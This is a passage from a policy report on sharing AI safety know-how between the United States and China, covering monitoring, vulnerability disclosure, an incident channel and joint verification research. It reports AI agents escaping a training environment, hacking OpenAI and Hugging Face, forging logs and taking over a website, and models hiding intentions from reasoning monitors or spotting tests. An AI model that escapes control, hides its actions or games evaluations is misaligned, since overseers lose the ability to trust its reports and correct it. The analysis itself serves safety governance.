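|---|---|---|
| The mixture of data used in training | Yes | How the company makes its models capable |
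| Failed attempts | Mostly, if somebody kept records | Which research isn't worth the computing power |
| Internal test sets | Yes | Which abilities the company is worried about |
| Monitoring practice | Partly | How to avoid being caught |
| Judgement about results | Very little | Not much from one judgement, but the person who makes it knows a lot else |

Monitoring relies on both software and unpublished know-how. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day and its monitor flags one in a thousand as suspicious. Staff may have time to read only 500 of the 10,000 flagged conversations. The company could easily share the monitor's software, but it would be harder to explain how experienced staff choose which 500 to read.

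Researchers most need judgement when a result looks good. If a model stops lying on a test, it may have become more honest, or it may have recognized that it was being tested, as DeepSeek's model often did in Concordia AI's assessment. A researcher who has been fooled by such a result before will know what to check next.

Details that look unimportant can matter as much in AI as they did with the laser. Anthropic found this when it left out one rewriting step while training Claude.

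A report by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some evidence of how much a leading company withholds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

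This assessment covered the speed of research, which is especially sensitive, so Anthropic may withhold a much smaller share of its alignment work. An earlier Anthropic risk report had fewer gaps. Its public version left out five passages that METR saw, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Both cases involve Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Google withholds.

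Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Neither reason is specific to China, and Anthropic also keeps this information from its American competitors.

### Ding on sharing safety technology with an enemy

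*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share nuclear safety technology. A nuclear state has good reason to help its rivals prevent accidents and unauthorized launches, because it could be the victim. Yet states with this shared interest often fail to cooperate. Ding argues that whether they cooperate depends partly on how complex the technology is.

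If a safety device is simple, one government can explain the idea and the other can build its own version. Their scientists don't need to spend much time together, and neither side has to reveal how its weapons work. If the device is complex, the recipient also needs tacit knowledge, which its engineers can get only by working closely with people who have it. The two sides may then have to discuss the weapons that the device protects. The helper could give away secrets about its own warheads, and the recipient may suspect that the helper has come to spy or to learn how to disable its arsenal.

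Rivals can still share complex technology, but only if their scientists trust each other, and that trust takes years to develop. Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around 2000 and Russia after the Cold War. American and Russian scientists worked together for years to secure Russia's nuclear material. American cooperation with China and Pakistan on protecting nuclear weapons was much more limited.

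Hostility alone can't easily explain this pattern. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when US-Soviet relations were far worse than US-China relations were in the 1990s.

A permissive action link prevents soldiers from arming a nuclear weapon until they enter a code, which they receive only when their leaders authorize its use. A Soviet engineer who understood that much could design a lock for Soviet weapons without seeing an American warhead or showing the Americans a Soviet one. Later American locks were built into the weapon so that tampering would disable it, and explaining how to do that would reveal more about the warhead.

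Past contact between scientists doesn't guarantee future contact. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that when China and the United States began cooperating on nuclear science after the early 1970s, China was "eager to learn" and the United States was far ahead. In 2016, the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. A decade later, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit that still brings experts from both countries together.

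### Which AI safety methods are simple enough to describe?

An AI safety method resembles the early nuclear lock if a competent engineer can build it from a description that reveals little about the rest of the system.

One candidate is advice about training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that if developers punish a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. The lesson can be stated in one sentence without revealing how OpenAI trains its models. It would be useful to Zhipu, which monitors GLM-5.3's reasoning.

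A rule that an AI agent can't delete files or move money until a person approves is also easy to describe, and its purpose is close to that of a permissive action link. Releasing a model in stages is easy to describe too, and Zhipu did it with GLM-5.3 without any obvious help from an American company.

Training a model to have good values is more like the later locks. The result depends on the data, the model's earlier training and many small choices, and a company that explained all of them would reveal a lot about how it builds its products. Monitoring and interpretability are in between. Their software and basic methods are public, but staff have to adapt them to each model and learn to interpret the results.

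Chinese companies have removed one obstacle by publishing their models' weights, which lets American researchers examine the models directly. The researchers still can't see the companies' training data or unpublished tests.

The easiest methods to share may also be the least valuable, since a rival could probably think of them without help. Chinese engineers can work out for themselves, for example, that a person should approve an AI's dangerous actions. But hearing that an idea works can still be useful. Before 1970, experts had assured the Canadian scientists that their laser was impossible. Most British scientists learned otherwise from a short note in *New Scientist*, which had too little detail for them to build the laser but showed them that it was worth trying. An American company could likewise announce that a method had worked on its largest model, without saying exactly how.

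### People who carry know-how

Collins traced twelve transfers of knowledge between laboratories, four of which involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or student placement. An AI researcher who changes jobs or returns home takes everything they know with them, which may include knowledge of training, data and future products as well as safety.

A visit is easier to control, because the host decides what to show. But the visitors who can learn the most are experts from competing laboratories, whom the host has the most reason to distrust. Personal relationships can overcome some of that distrust. Most of the links between the laser laboratories grew out of earlier exchanges or acquaintances, including one that began because a scientist had been best man at a wedding.

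Using outside evaluators is another way to give experts limited access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators also received company equipment and workspace. METR had begun assessing Anthropic's research in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

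Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact non-public information from METR's reports on its research. METR can then tell readers that Anthropic has done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

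The rule didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These ties are a weakness in an auditor, but they are much like the friendships that helped the laser builders learn from one another.

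The METR arrangement would do little to spread safety methods to China. A Chinese company that reads METR's reports can learn how worried to be about Anthropic's models, but the redactions remove the details it would need to copy Anthropic's work. The evaluators learn much more than they publish. Anthropic can probably rely on an American non-profit to keep its secrets. It would have much less control over Chinese evaluators once they went home, and a Chinese company would have the same problem with American evaluators. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable to both, though they would still have to keep secrets from two governments that wanted them.

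### How far the history applies to AI

We can't tell from these cases how much AI safety knowledge is tacit. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser and couldn't get it to work. Software is much easier to copy, so Inspect should work in Beijing much as it does in London. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for training large models and interpreting the results than for running a standard test.

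The barrier may also be temporary. A few years after the laser was announced, a journal published unusually detailed instructions for building one, with scale drawings and part numbers, and companies were selling finished lasers. A British and a French laboratory had come within six months of the Canadians on the more advanced design. Chinese AI companies are about as close to the American leaders and could likewise rediscover much of what the leaders know.

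AI may speed this up. A rival with agents like Anthropic's automated researchers could replace some missing experience with thousands of cheap experiments. Agents can also record every failed attempt, which human researchers seldom do. As agents do more of the work, more of a laboratory's know-how will exist in files, which are easier to share or steal than experience.

The nuclear cases are few and differed in politics as well as technology. Pakistan and China had different governments, arsenals and relations with Washington than the Soviet Union did, so Ding's comparison can't isolate the effect of complexity. The sharing of permissive action links also doesn't prove that American advice made Soviet weapons safer, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to stop their officers from launching weapons without orders and might have developed similar locks anyway. In addition, the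 two governments controlled all their countries' nuclear weapons, whereas private companies own most of the knowledge about AI safety and would need their own reasons to give it away.

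## Warning a rival about dangerous capabilities and incidents: the record so far

A developer can warn a rival about a danger without teaching it a safety method. When Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could build working cyberattacks, for example, it did not explain how to train a safer model. But a warning can also help attackers, and how much depends on the details it includes.

### Three levels of disclosure

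Suppose an American company finds that its new model can break into a popular web browser unaided. It could announce only that the danger exists, explain how its testers measured the ability, or publish everything needed to reproduce the attack.

| What the company discloses | Use to a rival developer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | Knows to test its own models and prepare safeguards | Learns that the attack is worth trying |
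| How testers measured it | Can run the same test and compare results | Learns which tasks to give a model and how much help it needs |
| How to reproduce it | Can confirm the exact result | Can carry out the attack |

A rival developer gets most of the benefit from the less detailed disclosures. If a Chinese developer knows that American models can break into browsers, it can expect its own models to be able to do so within months, and it can use the test to find out when they can. The working attack adds little, because the developer can decide whether to delay a release without it. Only the browser's maker needs the attack, because it has to fix the flaw.

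Disclosing an attack is most dangerous when the company explains how to reproduce it, but even news of the attack alone carries some risk because it can encourage others to try, as news of the Canadian laser did. The risk of describing a test depends on its subject. Describing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen may come close to providing a recipe, as the Carnegie Endowment conceded, while a success rate on hacking tasks reveals much less. Either could show how far ahead the company is.

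### How software makers receive warnings

Security researchers handle dangerous details through a standard practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately how to reproduce it, then waits for a fix before publishing the details. Many set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish anyway, because some makers would otherwise do nothing.

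Coordinated disclosure has worked between China and the United States. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately warned the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of computer systems. Apache released a fix the next month. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

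Chinese rules introduced that September require companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. If an American warns a Chinese company about a flaw, the Chinese government will therefore probably learn of it soon, perhaps before there is a fix. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret so that they can use them.

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI if the problem is in one company's product. A researcher who finds a way past the safeguards on Zhipu's online service can tell Zhipu, which can change its filter. Disclosure works badly for a dangerous capability, because any sufficiently advanced model may have it, so there is no single company to warn. If a model's weights are already public, there may be no fix. A rival government may also want a model that can exploit software flaws, whereas a browser's maker wants to fix the flaws in its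 product.

### When warnings outrun repairs

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company held the model back from general release and gave access to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could strengthen their software before similar models became common. It also reported flaws privately to the affected programs' maintainers and discussed the model's abilities with American officials.

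Anthropic named no Chinese organisation among its launch partners. It gave access to more than 40 other organisations without naming them all, but its restrictions on China make it unlikely that any was a Chinese company. Chinese users would still benefit from fixes to shared software such as Linux.

At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws had no fix, partly because Anthropic had found many of them recently. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check each report and then write and test a repair, and they don't have more time to do this when warnings arrive faster.

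Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a group of programs, and the maintainers can repair 200 a month in the order they arrive. A flaw reported at the end of the first month would wait four months for repair. The maintainers would miss a 90-day deadline for any flaw reported after about the first three weeks, and 9,600 flaws would be waiting after a year. If researchers published flaws at the deadline, attackers could still use thousands of them.

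Keeping the flaws secret gives maintainers limited extra time, because Chinese models are only months behind at hacking and will soon find many of the same flaws. Repairs also reveal the flaws they fix, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

An early warning to a rival state would therefore be most useful if it left out the flaws themselves. A government that knows a model like Mythos exists can tell its banks and hospitals to prepare for a flood of urgent repairs. The government might suspect a bluff, but a method Anthropic used could help make the warning credible. For some unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match, which proves that Anthropic had already written the document when it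 published the hash.

### What an incident notice would need to contain

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Nearly 700 agents were involved, and they forged computer logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

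OpenAI and outside researchers described the forged logs in late August. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Neither account mentions a warning to any Chinese body, and the US and Chinese governments had no special channel for sending one. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had a direct interest in the attack on Hugging Face because they distribute their models there and would want to know whether anyone had tampered with the files.

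The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for such a warning. In 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl, and a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Countries then drew up a convention on early notification, which China and the United States both joined. If radiation from an accident could affect other countries, the convention requires the state to report when and where the accident happened, its likely cause, and how it may develop.

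A notice about runaway AI agents would need similar facts. It should also explain whether anyone ordered the attack, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack might retaliate. The Hugging Face case suggests several other things to include:

- which systems the agents have reached, and whether any are still running
- which records they may have altered, so that investigators know what to trust
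- how other organisations can recognize the same activity on their own computers
- what has worked to stop the agents, and whom to call for more information

Early information would probably be incomplete, especially if the agents had forged records, but a government could send a short notice within hours and correct it later. It wouldn't need to explain how the company trained the agents or exactly how they broke in, because defenders can look for traces of the agents without knowing how to build them.

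Either the United States or China might need to warn the other about an AI incident. The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July, and that models from Google and China's Moonshot AI have also gone beyond the limits of safety tests.

### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued separate statements and announced no joint project. They held no second round before President Joe Biden left office, but he and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

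Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026, a month after the release of Mythos had increased concern in both countries. The governments agreed to a new round but gave few details, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed the idea in Beijing but did not formalize it.

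Before the next meeting, the United States suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a single anonymous source whom Reuters quoted in early September. The parts of the later agreement that news agencies quoted don't include this suggestion.

On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue was now established, that the two sides might meet again in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had not been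 part of those consultations.

Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House, using Trump's preferred name for AI, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same two agreements. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

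Both governments had agreed to create an incident channel but had not published any rules for using it. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), said the two countries would have to decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what to do if one of them failed to report. They would also need a shared definition of a major risk. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

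On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

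### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it's unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the AI dialogue. The White House had promised only that the next "exchange" would happen by November, which IANS took to mean the leaders' meeting. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after that meeting, described the next round as set for November and did not say it had taken place.

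After the leaders' meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

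Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these accounts describes rules for the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the channel could do

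If OpenAI's agents attacked a Chinese company, an incident channel could help that company find and stop them. But the channel wouldn't be a way to share safety research, so Moonshot wouldn't learn from it how to train agents that stay within their limits. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods is the closest thing to sharing research on the official agenda.

Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That discussion could lead them to share research, since a government that wants a rival's companies to run a test may have to explain how the test works.

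The channel may also go unused. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that an AI alert system requires the two countries only to recognize that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Sun thinks named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. The earlier failures are also an imperfect guide, because China was the injured party in 1999 and considered itself wronged in 2023, so refusing to talk was a way to protest. A government whose computers are under attack by runaway agents has more reason to take the call.

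It's harder to be sure that the country responsible would warn its rival, or that the rival would believe the warning. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely blame runaway AI agents, so a true report of escaped agents might sound like an excuse. Sharing records would help, but less if the agents had forged some of them.

Another weakness of the plan is that it gives companies no role, as Lim and Kok note. Companies will often know about an incident before their governments do. If OpenAI's agents threatened Alibaba, OpenAI would have to tell the American government, which would tell the Chinese government, which would tell Alibaba. Direct contact between the companies would be faster, and the American suggestion that companies share information might have allowed it. But a company has little reason to volunteer news that embarrasses it and helps its competitors, so companies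 "policing themselves" may not be enough.

Both governments may also fear revealing how advanced their AI is. A notice that agents had defeated a particular kind of defence would show what the agents could do. The sender can reduce this risk by describing the damage and leaving out the model's other abilities. If the agents have already attacked someone, the victim will know something about their abilities anyway.

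Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, thinks talking to China serves American security because the United States can learn about China's successes and failures in AI. Chow quotes her asking how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

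Chinese officials support the bilateral dialogue but want the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accuses the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Four days later, the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again.

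Because the dialogue began within the trade consultations, disputes over chips or tariffs could interrupt it. The governments could protect the incident channel by giving it permanent staff and keeping it open whenever trade talks stop.

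## Joint technical research: expert assessments and what has been done

American and Chinese officials could run an incident channel without their countries' scientists doing research together. If the governments also exchange methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent expects, they will have to decide which technical work is safe to do with a rival. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues tried to answer that question by comparing the risks of cooperation in four research areas.

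### Four risks and four areas

Working with a rival on safety could make AI more capable everywhere. A state that would rather be the only one with a new capability may dislike this, even if its rival gains no more than anyone else. Joint work could also help the rival catch up, through the results or through knowledge and equipment supplied for the project. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. For example, researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to it. And a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using shared computers to build something dangerous.

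Bucknall and colleagues rated each risk for research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of a model's abilities or safety.

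| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

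Protocols have the lowest risk ratings because the people who write them are mostly agreeing on how to describe what both sides already know. They don't need access to each other's AI systems and can leave out subjects that touch on national security. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples of this but consider them the exception.

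Verification is relatively safe because the two sides can choose in advance what to check. Checking a company's claim that it trained its model on a particular dataset reveals only whether the claim is true, while finding out what data the company used would reveal something new. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

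Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A partner could train a dangerous model on computers meant for safety research. But each side would be more likely to notice what the other was doing on a shared machine than on a private one.

No rating is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations to be harder, but they don't advise rivals to avoid those areas.

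### Why weapons tests are hard to share

Testing an AI system for a dangerous ability can take much the same knowledge as building that ability. American and Chinese scientists who wrote a joint test on biological weapons would therefore be teaching each other about those weapons. Tests for chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons have the same problem.

Testers also use techniques to get the best performance out of a model, so that they don't underestimate the danger. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. If a rival learns a better technique from a joint test, it may get a more capable model. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a target.

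Even allies keep some of this information from one another. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for deciding what evaluators should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It would do so partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep developers' models from learning the answers.

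Other tests carry much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues mention tests for false or biased content, and tests in several languages, which require help from people who speak them. Rivals could also study whether a model's training data included the test questions, which would inflate its scores. Testing the systems that monitor a model seems safer than testing the model itself. There have been early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private, so one side might eventually test the other's model without handing over its questions.

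### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are expert judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues did not test experimentally. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, so Chinese experts might rate some of the risks differently. Each area is also broad. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for stereotypes and tests for nerve-gas recipes, so a government would still have to judge each project separately.

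Bucknall and colleagues left assessing the benefits of cooperation to later research. A project may be safe because it transfers very little. They rated protocols as giving a rival minimal help, for example, because neither side has to share expertise that the other lacks. A government that chose projects only by these ratings might end up with work that teaches neither side much about making AI safe.

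Such work can still be valuable. For example, the new channel needs a shared definition of an incident. But the four areas leave out training methods for correcting faults such as deception, which may be what Chinese companies most need from American research. Some of those methods would probably be risky to share, judging by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but others probably would not, judging by the work of Anthropic's automated researchers.

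### A joint method for measuring training

One project that does fit the framework is a method for checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other of any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total depends on how many chips the developer used, how fast they ran and for how long. If 50,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer uses 40% of that speed for 60 days, the total is:

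50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

The developer would have to report this run. To check such reports, American and Chinese engineers could write an open-source program that records the chips' activity and calculates a total that both governments trust.

The program would do almost nothing to make AI more capable, because measuring a training run doesn't improve the model. It also doesn't have to help the rival in particular, because both sides can agree, as with the Open Skies sensors, that it will report only the total.

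Sensitive information is harder to protect. The engineers might need to know in detail how each side's chips work to record activity reliably. Some researchers are working on devices that wouldn't depend on the chip's design, which would reduce this need. Inspectors who visited a data centre to count the chips could also learn about its security. A Chinese company might not want to reveal which chips it has, given the American-led restrictions on buying them.

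One side could also hide a flaw in the program and use it to cheat later. In this example, the flaw would have to conceal only 5% of the chips' activity to bring the total down to 0.99 × 10²⁶, just below the limit. Hiding a run ten times as large would mean concealing more than 90% of the activity, which would be easier to detect in other ways, such as from the data centre's electricity use.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find bugs. Anyone could then look for hidden flaws, including experts whom neither government employs. This approach has probably become more effective since 2025, because AI models are now very good at finding software flaws. The Americans could search the code with Claude and the Chinese with GLM-5.3, so neither would have to trust the other's search.

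Open development wouldn't remove all the risk. An intelligence agency might pay more for a flaw than the official reward. A data centre might run a secretly altered copy of the program, or the flaw might be in the chips. Bucknall and colleagues therefore say that such methods need protection against physical tampering, or a second check such as inspecting particular shipments of chips.

This kind of work has a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control, but they already had a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests and wanted to be able to verify it. The United States and China have no agreement on training runs, so the benefit of a joint measuring tool would depend on whether they ever reached one.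 Having the tool might make that easier.

### Talks between scientists

Most organised contact between American and Chinese safety experts takes place in Track 2 dialogues, whose participants don't formally represent their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each meeting has produced a statement, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarizes the first four.

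| Meeting | Date | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 2024 | Red lines that AI developers should not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Misaligned AI and the need for cooperation |
| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks using AI |

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss nuclear weapons. The Venice meeting also produced one of the calls for verification research that Bucknall and colleagues cite.

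The London statement is the most practical of the five. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The scientists warned that within a year people with very little skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate their defences.

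Their recommendations keep the most sensitive research within each country. They want the leading AI countries to develop "domestic capacity" to test models for cyberattack and biological capabilities, so an American institute would not need to give a Chinese one its questions about pathogens. The coordination they recommend is mostly defensive, including sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks and checking orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't make dangerous sequences.

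The London group also proposed research that developers could share openly, including ways to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data. The scientists want researchers to publish open-source programs that do this. Such filters would be especially useful to Chinese companies that release their models' weights, because users can remove a classifier more easily than they can teach a model what was left out of its training data. The scientists accept in their statement that filtering would only slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

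In March 2026, a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, held a safety seminar with Yao and others at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance, began with a joint statement from Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

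### Agreeing on what to study

In April 2025, Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists from many countries to agree on the most important problems in safety research. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose authors include Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The paper divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also describes "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing their work even with competitors.

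The scientists cited Bucknall and colleagues for this idea but were slightly more optimistic. They listed certain risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation, along with verification and risk-management standards, whereas Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluations were harder to share. The two views are compatible if the scientists meant only the less sensitive evaluations.

A second meeting, held in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on the American side, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab on the Chinese side. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the report doesn't bind any company or government.

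DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't listed as contributors, so the report may represent Chinese safety researchers better than the engineers whose work most worries Americans. Five of the contributors, including Bucknall and Bengio, co-wrote the 2025 assessment, so the contributors' agreement that much safety research is in everyone's interest is not independent support for that assessment.

The 2026 report adds a fourth area of research, on how societies can withstand attacks and accidents that developers fail to prevent. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways of making dangerous knowledge hard to put back into an open-weight model. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. It draws on what leading developers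 already do, which makes it one of the few joint documents that pass on companies' working practices as well as listing problems.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, reviews existing research on what advanced AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work. The British government led the interim edition of May 2024, which involved the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including China and the United States. Yao and Zhang are among the scientists who have advised on the report.

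According to the Singapore meetings, 33 governments backed the full report in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The later figure counts only national governments, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that four countries withdrew. China Daily noted that the 2026 edition highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and China's framework for governing AI safety. Readers who don't know Chinese can therefore use the report to learn about Chinese policy. Writing the report together exposes few secrets because it reviews published research.

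### Joint tests without China

Government institutes in several countries have gone further and tested AI models together. Their network, founded in 2024, consists of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

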